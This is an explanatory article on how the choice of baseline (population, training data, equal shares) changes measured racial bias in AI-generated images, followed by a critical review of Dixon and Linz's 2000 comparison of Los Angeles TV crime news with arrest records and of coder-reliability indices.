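# Choosing baselines for measuring racial bias in generated images

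## What a baseline is and how a difference from it is measured

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. Most prompts do not mention race, but viewers will still take a realistic face to be White, Black, Asian or something else. Researchers therefore count how often each racial group appears when the prompt does not specify race, and ask whether some groups appear too often or too rarely. Their answers depend a good deal on what they compare the counts with.

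*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the three stages in which most current generators work. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A second network uses those numbers to change random noise, step by step, into a compressed picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt yields a different person each time, and evidence of bias might come from a thousand pictures of doctors but not from a single picture of a White doctor.

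In a bias audit, researchers run the same prompt many times and tally the results. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues prompted eight publicly available models, all released between 2023 and 2025, for a photorealistic portrait of a person and kept 1,000 faces from each. They repeated this with each of six emotion words added to the prompt, for a total of 56,000 faces. A classifier then assigned each face an apparent race, meaning race judged only from what is visible. The output distribution is the share of the faces that belongs to each racial group.

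Suppose 70 of 100 generated doctors look White. To tell whether White people are over- or underrepresented, we have to compare that share with another. The shares we compare against are called the baseline, or reference distribution. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias of an attribute as its observed probability minus its expected proportion in an "ideal reference distribution", so calculating a bias score requires choosing a reference distribution first.

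### Three kinds of baseline

A population baseline comes from official counts, such as a census, labour statistics, arrests or prison records. Auditors use one to check whether the output matches the world, and they have to choose which part of the world to compare it with. Wei and colleagues first used the whole world's population, which they estimate is about 11% White. Nobody publishes a global count by race, so they built one from United Nations population figures, treating Europe and Northern America as White, Sub-Saharan Africa as Black and so on, and correcting the United States and Canada with census data. They then repeated the comparison with regional figures, using American and European data for the Western models and Chinese data for the Chinese ones.

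The surplus of White faces in the Western models was smaller when measured against regional population figures instead of global ones. The choice of baseline mattered even more for Hunyuan-DiT, a Chinese model. About 90% of its faces looked Asian, which is far from the world figures but close to China's population, roughly 91% of which is Han Chinese. All eight models showed a surplus of young adults against both global and regional figures, so that result does not depend on which of the two baselines is used.

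A training-data baseline is each group's share of the images the model learned from. Auditors can use it to find out whether the model reproduces, reduces or increases the skew in its data. An increase is called bias amplification. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the bias of the output and the bias of the training data are each defined as a share minus the same ideal share, the ideal cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. People who disagree about what the pictures should look like can therefore still agree on how far the model moved from its data.

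When a model's training data serve as the baseline, people may still disagree about whether those data were acceptable, and judging that requires another baseline. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) examined a huge collection of web images and captions that developers have used to train generators. They recovered 79,902 usable faces from about a million sampled links, and two classifiers each estimated that 50 to 60% of the faces were White. They describe this as far above "a balanced 16% baseline", the one-sixth share each group would have if their six racial categories were equally common.

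That one sixth is an example of a normative target, a distribution that someone decides the images should have. *DebiasPI* (2025), which presents a method for steering a generator by rewriting prompts, calls this the "desired distribution". Equal shares depend on how many categories the auditor uses. Six categories give each group about 17%, four give 25%, and a split into White and non-White gives 50%. Merging two categories can therefore move the same images closer to equal shares or further from them.

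Population figures can also serve as a target for what generated images should show. An auditor who says that generated doctors should match the racial makeup of the medical workforce, rather than only reporting that they differ from it, needs to argue for that target, particularly if the workforce itself reflects past exclusion. Smith and colleagues found that equal shares and real-world proportions were both widely used as targets, mostly without any defence of the choice.

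Auditors can also compare a model's images for one prompt with its images for another, which requires no outside figures. When Wei and colleagues added the word "disgusted" to their prompt, the average White share across the eight models rose from 49.0% to 81.4%. This comparison isolates the effect of the word but doesn't show whether 49.0% was too high or too low.

### One set of pictures, four baselines

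The figures in the following table are invented. They describe a generator's output for the prompt "a doctor" and four baselines that an auditor might choose. The last two columns show how far each baseline is from the output.

| Invented shares, in % | White | Black | Asian | Latino | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for "a doctor" | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 | – | – |
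| The country's doctors | 60 | 6 | 22 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.053 |
| National population | 60 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.064 |
| Training images of doctors | 78 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.019 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.472 |

The simplest measure is the percentage-point difference, the output share p minus the baseline share q:

difference = p − q

Asians make up 10% of the pictures of doctors, which is 12 points below their share of the profession and 4 points above their share of the population. The pictures therefore underrepresent Asians relative to the profession and overrepresent them relative to the population. White people's share of the pictures is 10 points above their share of both the profession and the population, but 8 points below their share of the training images. This imaginary model has reduced the skew in its data, but someone who looked only at the workforce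 figures might well have blamed it for increasing it.

The representation ratio divides the two shares instead of subtracting them:

ratio = p / q

A ratio of 1 means a perfect match. Medical researchers use this ratio to measure how well groups are represented in clinical trials. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* counts a group as underrepresented below 0.8 and overrepresented above 1.2. Its denominator is the group's share of people with the disease, whereas *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?* uses census shares. This choice of denominator is similar to choosing between a profession and the general population as the baseline for generated images.

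Point differences and ratios can rank gaps differently. Compared with the profession, the White surplus of 10 points gives a ratio of 1.17, which is inside the clinical band, while the Latino surplus of 3 points gives a ratio of 1.25, which is outside it. The same point difference moves the ratio further from 1 when the group is small, so reporting both measures is sensible. Image auditors seldom set such a band in advance. According to Smith and colleagues, most name a target or only report a disparity, without saying how large a departure they would accept.

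### Distances that combine all the groups

Total variation distance puts the gaps for all groups into one number. It adds up their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the sum:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

With the profession as the baseline, the gaps are 10, 1, 12 and 3 points. They add up to 26, and half of that is 13 points, or 0.13. The sum is halved because every point one group gains is lost by another, so the sum counts each displaced point twice. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

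The half-sum has two useful interpretations. Researchers who study segregation apply it to neighbourhoods and call it the dissimilarity index, which *Relationship between body mass index and residential segregation in large cities* explains as the proportion of a group that would have to move house to produce an even distribution. By analogy, 13 of every 100 generated doctors would have to belong to a different group for the pictures to match the profession. *LiFT* (2020), a paper on a fairness toolkit for machine learning, describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Here that event is "White or Latino", which covers 85% of the pictures and 72% of the profession.

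Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, comes from information theory. It takes the logarithm of each ratio and weights it by the group's share:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) puts the output first, as the table does, while Wei and colleagues put the baseline first. For the invented doctors, putting the baseline first changes the figure for the profession from 0.053 to 0.065. KL values from two audits can therefore be compared directly only if both use the same order.

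Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is especially sensitive to groups that hardly ever appear in the images. When it is calculated from the baseline to the generated distribution, it is infinite if a group in the baseline never appears in the images. In the results of Wei and colleagues, Kolors and SANA 1.5 had almost the same total variation distance from the world's racial shares (0.74 and 0.72), but their KL divergences were 1.96 and 5.07. Kolors had produced three Black faces in 1,000 and SANA none, and SANA's value is presumably finite only because the software replaced zero with a tiny number. A few images can therefore more than double the measured bias. Wei and colleagues also report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

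*Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends using KL and total variation distance together, on the ground that one metric is not enough. Using both helps with the quirks of each formula, but neither shows which groups are underrepresented. In the invented table, the output is almost equally far from the profession (0.13) and the population (0.14). Nearly all of the shortfall relative to the profession is in Asian doctors, but relative to the population the shortfall is in Black and Latino doctors, with none in Asian doctors. A remedy designed for one of these gaps would do little for the other and could make it worse.

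Two models can have the same overall distance from a baseline but err in opposite directions on a particular group. Wei and colleagues measured a racial distance of 0.23 from the world population for both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Black people make up 16.9% of that baseline, but they made up 13.9% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's faces and 20.1% of Qwen-Image's.

The direction of a difference also matters when comparing prompts. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in generated images, scores direction separately. A model that draws too many White people for both "rich" and "poor" probably overrepresents them in general because of its training data. If it draws too many for "rich" but too few for "poor", it associates race with wealth, which is a different and arguably worse fault.

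Broad categories also hide differences within the groups they combine. If the auditor of the invented doctors merged Asian and Latino into one group, the Asian deficit and the Latino surplus would partly cancel, and the distance from the profession would fall from 0.13 to 0.10 even though the images were the same. Wei and colleagues pooled Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces because their classifier confused them, and acknowledge that they cannot detect skews within that group.

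Combinations of traits can also be underrepresented. In images from the model FLUX, 36% of faces were female and 8.8% were Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women, compared with about 5.3% expected from the world population. An audit of race alone would have missed most of this shortfall.

### Sampling error

Every share in an audit is an estimate from a limited number of pictures, and another batch from the same prompt would give a slightly different one. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use the standard formula for the margin of error, which at the usual 95% level is:

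margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of images. Suppose the invented doctors came from 100 images. For the Asian share of 10%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or about 6 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 4% to 16%. The profession's 22% is well above this range, so 100 images are enough to conclude that Asian doctors are underrepresented relative to the profession. But the range includes the population's 6%, so we can't yet conclude that they are overrepresented relative to the population. With 1,000 images, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and both conclusions hold.

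The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many images. Some early audits used small samples. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) used 50 images for each basic occupation prompt, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a share near one half.

Distances also come out too high on average in small samples. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved this for several summaries of how a model's accuracy varies between groups in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, and the same reasoning applies to distances. Chance pushes some shares up and others down, but a distance ignores the sign of each difference, so chance deviations in either direction count as gaps. A generator that reproduced the invented training shares exactly would still show an average distance of about 0.05 in samples of 100, which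 is not far below the 0.08 in the table.

KL has the same problem. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the leading error term for estimates of entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups. With r groups and n images, the entropy estimate is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n), so KL with the output first is too high by the same amount. For four groups and 100 images, that is 0.015, most of the 0.019 that the table shows for the training images.

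A chi-squared test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, and Wei and colleagues ran one on all eight of their models. With four groups, the statistic must exceed 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level. For 100 invented doctors, it is 9.1 with the profession as the baseline and 11.4 with the population, but only 4.1 with the training images. An auditor therefore could not tell from this sample whether the model had changed the skew in its training data.

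These calculations account only for sampling error. If a classifier regularly labels Latino faces as White, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share. Prompt wording can also affect the results, so *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, spread its 3,200 images over four neutral prompts with the same meaning.

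## Los Angeles television news compared with arrest records

In the 1990s, decades before anyone audited an image generator, several researchers counted criminals and police officers in American television crime coverage by apparent race. They then had to choose a baseline to compare the counts with. Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, made three comparisons using one sample of local news from Los Angeles. They believed that no earlier study of lawbreakers and police on television had combined all three.

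An intergroup comparison is between two groups in the same role, for example by counting how many Black suspects the news shows for every white one. An interrole comparison is between two roles for the same group, such as Latino suspects and Latino police officers. An interreality comparison is between a group's share of a role on screen and its share in an outside record. Dixon and Linz used arrest records for suspects and employment figures for police officers.

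Only the interreality comparison can show whether the coverage matches anything outside television. Dixon and Linz kept the other two because they describe the mix of people viewers see, and researchers can calculate them easily and follow them over time.

The paper uses "perpetrators" for everyone a story connected with a crime, whether or not a court had convicted them. The police were still looking for some of them.

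### Earlier studies of crime news

Each of the earlier studies had used one or two of these comparisons. Entman (1992), in *Blacks in the News*, made an intergroup comparison of how four Chicago stations treated Black and white people accused of crimes. Among the accused shown in moving pictures, 38% of Black people and 18% of white people were being held by a police officer. The stations also put names on the photographs of 49% of the Black accused and 65% of the white accused. Dixon and Linz repeat this second result without mentioning that it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

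Entman studied how Chicago news treated suspects, rather than how many of each race it showed. Of the 321 stories that showed a Black or white suspect, 72% showed a white one. Dixon and Linz found the reverse in Los Angeles, with more Black suspects than white ones.

Mary Beth Oliver (1994) made an interreality comparison, checking police reality shows such as *Cops* against real-world figures. Dixon and Linz report that Black people were 36% of the suspects on these shows and 30% of the suspects in FBI arrest figures, but only 9% of the officers on screen, compared with 17% of officers employed.

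*The Treatment of Persons of Color in Local Television News* (Romer, Jamieson and de Coteau, 1998) studied 14 weeks of news on three Philadelphia stations and found that people of colour appeared more often as perpetrators than as victims. Dixon and Linz cite this as an interrole comparison, although Romer and his colleagues also compared their counts with the city's homicide rates.

Sorenson, Peterson Manz and Berk (1998), in *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide*, compared 2,782 homicide stories in the *Los Angeles Times* with the 9,442 homicides in Los Angeles County from 1990 through 1994. According to Dixon and Linz, Sorenson et al. found that the newspaper underrepresented Latinos as suspects. Dixon and Linz could find no earlier content analysis of Latinos on television news.

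### Matching the broadcasts to the records

Dixon and Linz sampled seven English-language channels over 20 weeks between October 1995 and June 1996. Each week they drew two half-hour slots at random for each channel and kept the news programmes that fell between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. The recordings formed a composite week, which contained nearly every regular news programme on each channel, drawn from different weeks. This reduces the risk that one large event will dominate the sample. They recorded 118 programmes and lost two to technical faults, which left 116.

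Ten trained undergraduates then coded the race of perpetrators and police officers, mostly from what they could see on screen. They used the California Department of Justice's racial categories so that the television and arrest counts would have the same four groups: Black, white, Latino and other.

To make the crimes comparable, the researchers also kept only those committed in Los Angeles and Orange counties, and only offences that the state's Department of Justice tracks. The arrest figures came from the same two counties for 1995 and 1996.

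They removed every story about O. J. Simpson, the former football star whom a jury had acquitted of two murders four days before the sampling began. Simpson was Black, and the stories about him would have raised the Black count because of a single case. Entman had a similar problem in Chicago, where 41 stories concerned a white couple charged with killing their child. When he left those stories out of his figures for violent crime, the racial difference in police restraint was no longer statistically significant.

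The television and arrest data still differed in two ways. Television news shows suspects whom the police have not caught, and arrest records leave them out. Television may also show the same defendant in several newscasts, whereas Dixon and Linz assumed the arrest figures counted each defendant once. Either difference would distort the racial comparison if it affected some groups more than others, but the researchers found no significant racial difference in how often the news showed suspects still at large (p = 0.45) or repeated the same perpetrator (p = 0.72).

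### What the comparisons found

In the interreality results below, the first row for each role gives the shares on television and the second gives the shares in the official record.

| Share, in % | Black | White | Latino | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perpetrators on television | 37 | 21 | 29 | 13 |
| All arrests | 21 | 28 | 47 | 4 |
| Felony perpetrators on television | 44 | 18 | 34 | 4 |
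| Felony arrests | 25 | 23 | 47 | 5 |
| Police officers on television | 14 | 69 | 10 | 7 |
| Police officers employed | 11 | 59 | 25 | 5 |

Black people made up 37% of the perpetrators on television news and 21% of the people arrested, a difference of 16 percentage points. The news underrepresented Latinos as perpetrators by 18 points and white people by 7. White people were 69% of the officers on screen and 59% of those employed, while Latinos were 10% of the officers on screen and 25% of those employed. Black officers were slightly overrepresented, but the difference was within the margin of error.

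Dixon and Linz describe the Black surplus as larger for felonies, the more serious crimes such as murder. In percentage points it is, at 19 for felonies and 16 for all crimes, but the representation ratio is 1.76 in both cases. The total variation distance between television and the arrest records is lower for felonies, at 0.19 compared with 0.25 for all crimes, because the gaps for the other three groups are smaller.

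The intergroup comparison starts from raw counts of 69 Black, 55 Latino and 40 white perpetrators. For every white perpetrator, there were 1.72 Black and 1.37 Latino perpetrators. For felonies, these ratios rose to 2.46 and 1.92.

Dixon and Linz say Black people were "more likely" than white people to appear as perpetrators, which is easy to misread. Their ratio compares the number of Black perpetrators on screen with the number of white perpetrators. To find out how likely a Black or white resident was to appear as a perpetrator, a researcher would also have to divide each number by the size of that group's population. A group can have fewer perpetrators on screen than another and still have a higher rate per resident.

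In the interrole comparison, the news showed 3.83 Black perpetrators for every Black officer and 4.23 Latino perpetrators for every Latino officer. For white people the ratio was 0.43, so white officers outnumbered white perpetrators by more than two to one. Counting only felonies changed the ratios to 3.56 for Black people, 3.85 for Latino people and 0.28 for white people.

### Why the Latino result changes direction

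All three comparisons suggest that the news overrepresented Black people as perpetrators, but they give conflicting results for Latinos. The news showed more Latino perpetrators than white perpetrators and far more Latino perpetrators than Latino officers, but Latinos made up a much smaller share of perpetrators on the news than of arrests. Dixon and Linz concluded that, in the first two comparisons, the news seemed to link Latinos with crime even though it underrepresented them as criminals.

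The intergroup ratio of Latino to white perpetrators on television was 1.37. That is too high if the ratio ought to be 1, with as many Latino perpetrators as white ones, but too low if it ought to match the arrest records, which contain 47 Latinos for every 28 white people, or 1.68 to one. The ratio of Black to white perpetrators was 1.72 on television and 0.75 in the arrest records, so the television ratio was too high by either standard.

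The interrole ratio also has a baseline, though a less obvious one. If the stations had kept their total numbers of perpetrators and officers but matched the racial shares in the official records, they would still have shown about 2.7 Latino perpetrators for every Latino officer and about 0.7 white perpetrators for every white officer. An accurate newscast would therefore have produced a Latino ratio above 1. The actual Latino ratio was higher still, at 4.23, because the news underrepresented Latino officers even more than Latino perpetrators.

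Television news showed 1.92 Latino felony perpetrators for every white one, close to the ratio of 2.04 in the arrest records, so its portrayal of Latinos was about accurate relative to white people. The Latino share of felony perpetrators on television was still 13 points below the Latino share of felony arrests, because the four groups' shares must add up to 100% and the Black share was 19 points too high. An interreality gap for one group may therefore be mostly a by-product of a gap for another.

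The Latino result did not fit well with the theory Dixon and Linz had started from, that of an "ethnic blame discourse", a habit of presenting crimes by minorities as harm done to the white majority. That theory predicts that the news will show too many Latino perpetrators as well as too many Black ones. To explain the result, they suggested that language barriers and a shortage of Latino reporters kept English-language stations from covering Latino neighbourhoods. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their sample contained no Spanish-language stations for comparison.

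They similarly suggested that white officers were overrepresented because reporters like to interview senior officers. By their account, Black and Latino people made up less than 2% of officers above the rank of sergeant. If most of the officers on screen were senior, the whole police force is the wrong baseline. Black and Latino officers were 24% of those on television, which is below their share of the force but far above their share of its upper ranks.

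### How firm the numbers are

Dixon and Linz calculated a 95% margin of error for each share on television and counted a gap as significant if it exceeded that margin. The margin for the Black share of perpetrators was 7 points. They write that the Black surplus could be as low as 11 points or as high as 25, but a surplus of 16 points, plus or minus 7, gives a range of 9 to 23. This mistake does not affect the conclusion, since both ranges are well above zero.

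The evidence that white perpetrators were underrepresented is weaker. The gap is 7 points, with a margin of error of 6. That margin fits a sample of about 190 perpetrators, the number implied by the raw counts and percentages, but the paper's chi-squared test lists only 126. With 126 perpetrators, the margin would be about 7 points, as large as the gap. For felonies, the white gap of 5 points was not significant even by the paper's own margins. In a companion article on crime victims, *Race and the misrepresentation of victimization on local television news* (2000), Dixon and Linz reported that white people were neither over- nor underrepresented as perpetrators.

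Dixon and Linz used chi-squared tests to ask whether the four groups' shares on screen differed from one another, which amounts to a baseline of equal shares. The tests therefore cannot show whether those shares differed from the groups' shares of arrests. That comparison relies only on the margins of error.

Those margins are probably too narrow. The usual formula treats every perpetrator as a separate random draw, but a suspect who appears in five newscasts counts five times. The researchers' check suggests that this repetition did not favour one race, but five appearances by one person still provide less information about the news in general than appearances by five different people. The Black and Latino gaps are more than twice their margins and could still exceed much wider ones, but the white gap could not.

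### The mix of crimes

Dixon and Linz compared television news with arrest records for the same list of offences, but did not match the proportions of each offence. Police make many arrests for common offences, while television news disproportionately covers murder. In *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar examined 3,014 crime stories that English-language stations in Los Angeles broadcast in 1996 and 1997, and found that 83% were about violent crime. Murder made up less than 1% of crime in the county but was the subject of 17% of the stories.

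The mix of crimes a station covers matters because a racial group's share of arrests differs between offences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group accounts for 35% of arrests for violent crime and 20% of other arrests, and that 30% of all arrests are for violent crime. Its share of all arrests is then 24.5%. A station that devoted 83% of its crime coverage to violence would show the group as about 32% of perpetrators, even if it chose suspects at random within each type of crime. The gap of nearly 8 points would come entirely from the choice of crimes.

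Gilliam and Iyengar judged the proportion of Black people in crime news to be "not that much out of line" with the county's Black arrest rate, which appears to contradict Dixon and Linz. The disagreement seems to lie mainly in the arrest figure each pair of researchers had in mind, because their counts of people on screen were similar. In violent stories, about two-thirds of the suspects were minorities and half of those were Black, so roughly a third of the suspects were Black.

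In *Where You Live and What You Watch*, Gilliam, Valentino and Beckman (2002) summarised an earlier study of Los Angeles news. They wrote that the stations distorted Black crime rates mainly by concentrating on violent crime, not by singling out Black criminals.

Dixon and Linz partly addressed this problem by separating felonies from other crimes. Counting only felonies raises the Black share of arrests from 21% to 25%. But television mostly ignores property crimes, which Gilliam and Iyengar describe as the largest category of felony arrests. A closer baseline would weight the racial shares of arrests for each offence by how often that offence appeared on the news. Any remaining gap would reflect which suspects the stations chose to show, given the crimes they chose to cover.

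Dixon and Linz discussed the emphasis on violent street crime as a cause of Black overrepresentation. Whether to count it as part of the bias or adjust the baseline for it depends on the question. The choice of crimes is part of the distortion if a viewer wants to know whether the news gives a fair picture of who is arrested, but an editor who wants to know whether the newsroom treats Black and white murder suspects alike should adjust for it first.

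### Arrests as a measure of crime

Arrest rates measure what the police do, and Dixon and Linz acknowledge in a footnote that these rates may result from racial discrimination. They cite figures from the psychologist James Jones, who reported in 1986 that police arrested Black people twice as often as white people. They give three reasons for using arrests anyway.

Their first reason for using arrest figures is that no other government information on the race of perpetrators was available to them. This explains the choice, but it doesn't make arrests a better measure of who commits crimes. Other crime records exist, each with its own faults, and a finding is more convincing if it holds across several of them.

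Their second reason is that no evidence suggests viewers distinguish between suspects the police are seeking and those they have arrested. Journalists do try to mark a suspect's legal status. In *Television news perpetuates unfair stereotypes of minorities*, the managing editor of KNBC News, one of the sampled stations, told Fishman (1998) that his newsroom used words such as "suspect" and "alleged" for this reason. But viewers may not keep track of such details. In an experiment by Gilliam and Iyengar, more than 60% of people who watched a crime story with no suspect in it later recalled seeing one.

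If viewers never notice the difference between wanted and arrested suspects, that helps to justify counting them together in the television data. But it has no bearing on whether the police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct.

The third reason is that public officials use arrest reports to make policy. This makes the reports important, but officials can base policy on biased figures. The comparison may also be circular, since reporters get much of their crime news from the police. If the police concentrated on one group and the stations reported those arrests, the news would closely match the arrest records, and both would misrepresent who commits crimes.

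None of the three reasons answers the objection, but the objection weakens some results more than others. If the police arrested Black people out of proportion to their offending, the true Black share of offenders was probably below 21%, and television exaggerated it by more than the 16 points the study reported. If the police also arrested too many Latinos, the true Latino share was below 47%, and the shortage of Latinos on television was smaller than it looked. That shortage would no longer be statistically significant if the true share were about 35% or lower. The Latino shortage, which made the study distinctive, is therefore the finding that depends most on arrest records reflecting actual offending.

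The University of Michigan's press release on the results, *TV news and minority lawbreakers*, left out this qualification. It reported the Black share of criminals as 37% on the news and 21% "in reality", but the 21% is a share of arrests.

### A later study of the same stations' market

Dixon repeated the study with Los Angeles broadcasts from 2008 to 2012. He found that the shares of Black and Latino perpetrators on television now matched the official records, according to *Racial bias and news media reporting* from the Journalist's Resource. The overrepresentation of white people among police officers had grown. They were 73% of the officers on screen and 53% of those employed, compared with 69% and 59% in the earlier study.

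The new sample included Spanish-language broadcasts from Univision, which the first sample had left out, so the choice of stations may explain some of the change in the Latino figures. Dixon called for larger samples to confirm the trend. The 2000 figures are still good evidence about the news of the mid-1990s, but poor evidence of what Los Angeles stations showed fifteen years later.

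## How crime-news coders and image audits decide a person's race

Every percentage in Dixon and Linz's study depends on how ten students sorted the people in crime stories into racial groups. Image auditors have to sort generated faces in the same way, and some of the gaps they report may come from the labelling rather than the image generator.

### The Los Angeles codebook

Dixon and Linz took their four categories from the arrest records. Their coders first looked for direct evidence of a suspect's race: video footage, a mug shot, an artist's sketch, a photograph or a spoken statement. If a story contained none of these, they inferred race from other clues. A surname such as Martinez suggested a Latino suspect, and a white mother on screen suggested a white one. Coders could also rely on earlier news reports, such as those that had identified the singer Selena's killer as Latina.

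The surname clue works better for Latinos than for other groups, since many Black and white Americans share surnames. Among suspects who never appeared on screen, the coders could probably identify Latinos more often than suspects of other groups. This would have raised the Latino share of perpetrators, so it can't explain why that share was 18 points below the Latino share of arrests.

When a story involved several suspects or officers, the coders recorded the race of the majority. If a group had no clear majority, they noted the main races present and estimated how many people belonged to each, choosing a low number when unsure.

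A majority rule favours the more common race. Suppose every story showed a group of three officers drawn at random from the two counties' police, who were 59% white and 11% Black. About 63% of the stories would have a white majority, but only about 3% would have a Black one. The effect on the published shares was probably small, because Dixon and Linz write that such groups came up in only "a few cases".

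### When race is not visible

Many crime stories never show or describe a suspect. In Gilliam and Iyengar's sample, only 52% of the reports on violent crime referred to one. Their finding that two-thirds of suspects were minorities therefore applies to about half of the stories about violent crime.

Leaving out stories that don't show the suspect skews the racial shares unless stations are equally likely to show suspects of every race. Suppose 40 of 100 suspects are Black and 60 are white, and stations show the faces of 60% of the Black suspects but only 40% of the white ones. Coders would see 24 suspects of each race and report a Black share of 50% instead of 40%.

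Guessing a suspect's race can introduce bias. In Gilliam and Iyengar's experiment, some viewers recalled seeing a suspect in a story that hadn't shown one, and 70% of those viewers remembered an African American. Coders watch the same kind of news and may have similar expectations, so there is good reason to give them a short list of clues they can use to decide race.

*Racial and incident discrepancies in news media reporting*, a study of how local news covers the deaths of infants and children, was more cautious. The researchers judged race by sight and accepted that they could not determine ethnicity (in American usage, mainly whether someone is Latino). They calculated racial rates for only two of their six causes of death because the news did not show race consistently for the other four.

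A third option is to look up the person's race in official records. Beard, Eschliman and colleagues (2026), in *Examining disparities in harmful reporting on community firearm violence*, matched Philadelphia television stories to the police department's list of shooting victims, using the date, time and description of each shooting. The first attempt left 35 of 323 clips unmatched, and further checks, some with help from the department's research team, reduced that to four. They took each victim's race from the police list, so the victim did not have to appear on screen.

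This takes a lot of work, and it would be harder for suspects, whom the police may never identify. *Quantifying racial disparities in media representations of gun violence at scale* (Bagley, Burtner and colleagues, 2026) sorted 35,991 newspaper and web articles from across the United States by the racial makeup of the neighbourhood where each shooting happened. This method doesn't require judging any individual's race, but it can't show whether reporters treat a Black suspect and a white suspect from the same neighbourhood differently.

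### How well the Los Angeles coders agreed

Dixon and Linz gave their coders about 30 hours of training. All ten then labelled the same five programmes so the researchers could measure how consistent they were. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which coders agree, but coders who guessed would also agree some of the time, so researchers use reliability statistics to correct for chance agreement.

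Dixon and Linz chose an index called Iᵣ, which Perreault and Leigh had published in 1989. It rests on a simple model of two coders. Each labels a share Iᵣ of the cases reliably, so both are reliable in Iᵣ² of the cases, and they always agree on those. On the remaining cases they agree only by luck, once in every k cases if there are k categories. Their total agreement A is therefore:

A = Iᵣ² + (1 − Iᵣ²) / k

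Solving for Iᵣ gives the formula in the paper:

Iᵣ = √[(A − 1/k) × k/(k − 1)]

Suppose two coders agree on 94% of suspects and have four categories. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.94 leaves 0.69, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.92. The square root of that is Iᵣ, about 0.96, which is also the median that Dixon and Linz reported for the race of suspects. Iᵣ is higher than the raw agreement, even though it corrects for luck, because it describes the reliability of one coder, while agreement depends on two.

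The better-known alternative is Cohen's kappa, where C is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Researchers calculate C from how often each coder used each category. If both coders label 91% of people white, they will agree on "white" in about 83% of cases (0.91 × 0.91) even if they assign the labels at random.

Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often the coders actually used each category, while Iᵣ assumes they are equally likely to use every category, which is why its formula contains 1/k. Dixon and Linz reversed this when they rejected kappa for assuming equal use. The table shows the effect of this difference for two coders who agree on 94% of cases and who each use any given one of the four categories as often as the other does.

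| How often both coders use the four categories | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | Iᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 37%, 21%, 29%, 13% (suspects on Los Angeles news) | 28% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 91%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Dixon and Linz had reason to worry that an index would penalise coders for rarely using a category that really was rare, and the last row shows that kappa can fall sharply in this situation. But the low value is also informative. With 100 suspects, the figures in that row could arise if the coders agreed on only two of the four people either had placed in each small group. An auditor who cares about small groups needs to know this, and Iᵣ would not show it.

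For suspects, the choice of index made little difference, because the coders used all four categories fairly often. The choice mattered more for police officers, 69% of whom were white. The median Iᵣ for officers was 0.90, which implies agreement of about 86%. If the coders used the categories in the same proportions as in the full sample, kappa would have been only about 0.71.

Beard and colleagues used a newer index, Gwet's AC₁, and required a score of at least 0.70 for every item in their codebook. AC₁ subtracts less for chance agreement as one category comes to dominate, which addresses Dixon and Linz's concern without assuming that coders use every category equally.

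None of these indices measures whether the labels are correct. If all ten students mistook a light-skinned Latino suspect for white, they would still agree perfectly.

### Labelling generated faces

Researchers can in principle check the race label given to a person in the news against a record, as Beard and colleagues did, but a generated face has no such record. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) write in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* that race is a subjective classification with "no possible ground truth", especially for artificial images. The classifier error rates that image auditors report therefore measure how often the classifier disagrees with human viewers.

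That is good enough for finding out what viewers see, but it causes problems when the auditor compares the result with a census, in which people usually report their own race. Someone who looks white to strangers may tick a different box. Police records such as Philadelphia's record the race the police reported, which is closer to apparent race, though an officer who has met someone knows more than a viewer who has seen one picture.

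Image auditors have used people, face classifiers and general-purpose AI models to label race. In Cordero, Zhao and colleagues' *Unveiling Bias*, one researcher labelled all 2,800 images generated by OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Without a second coder, nobody can measure how far the results depend on that researcher's judgement, though the labelling may well have been consistent.

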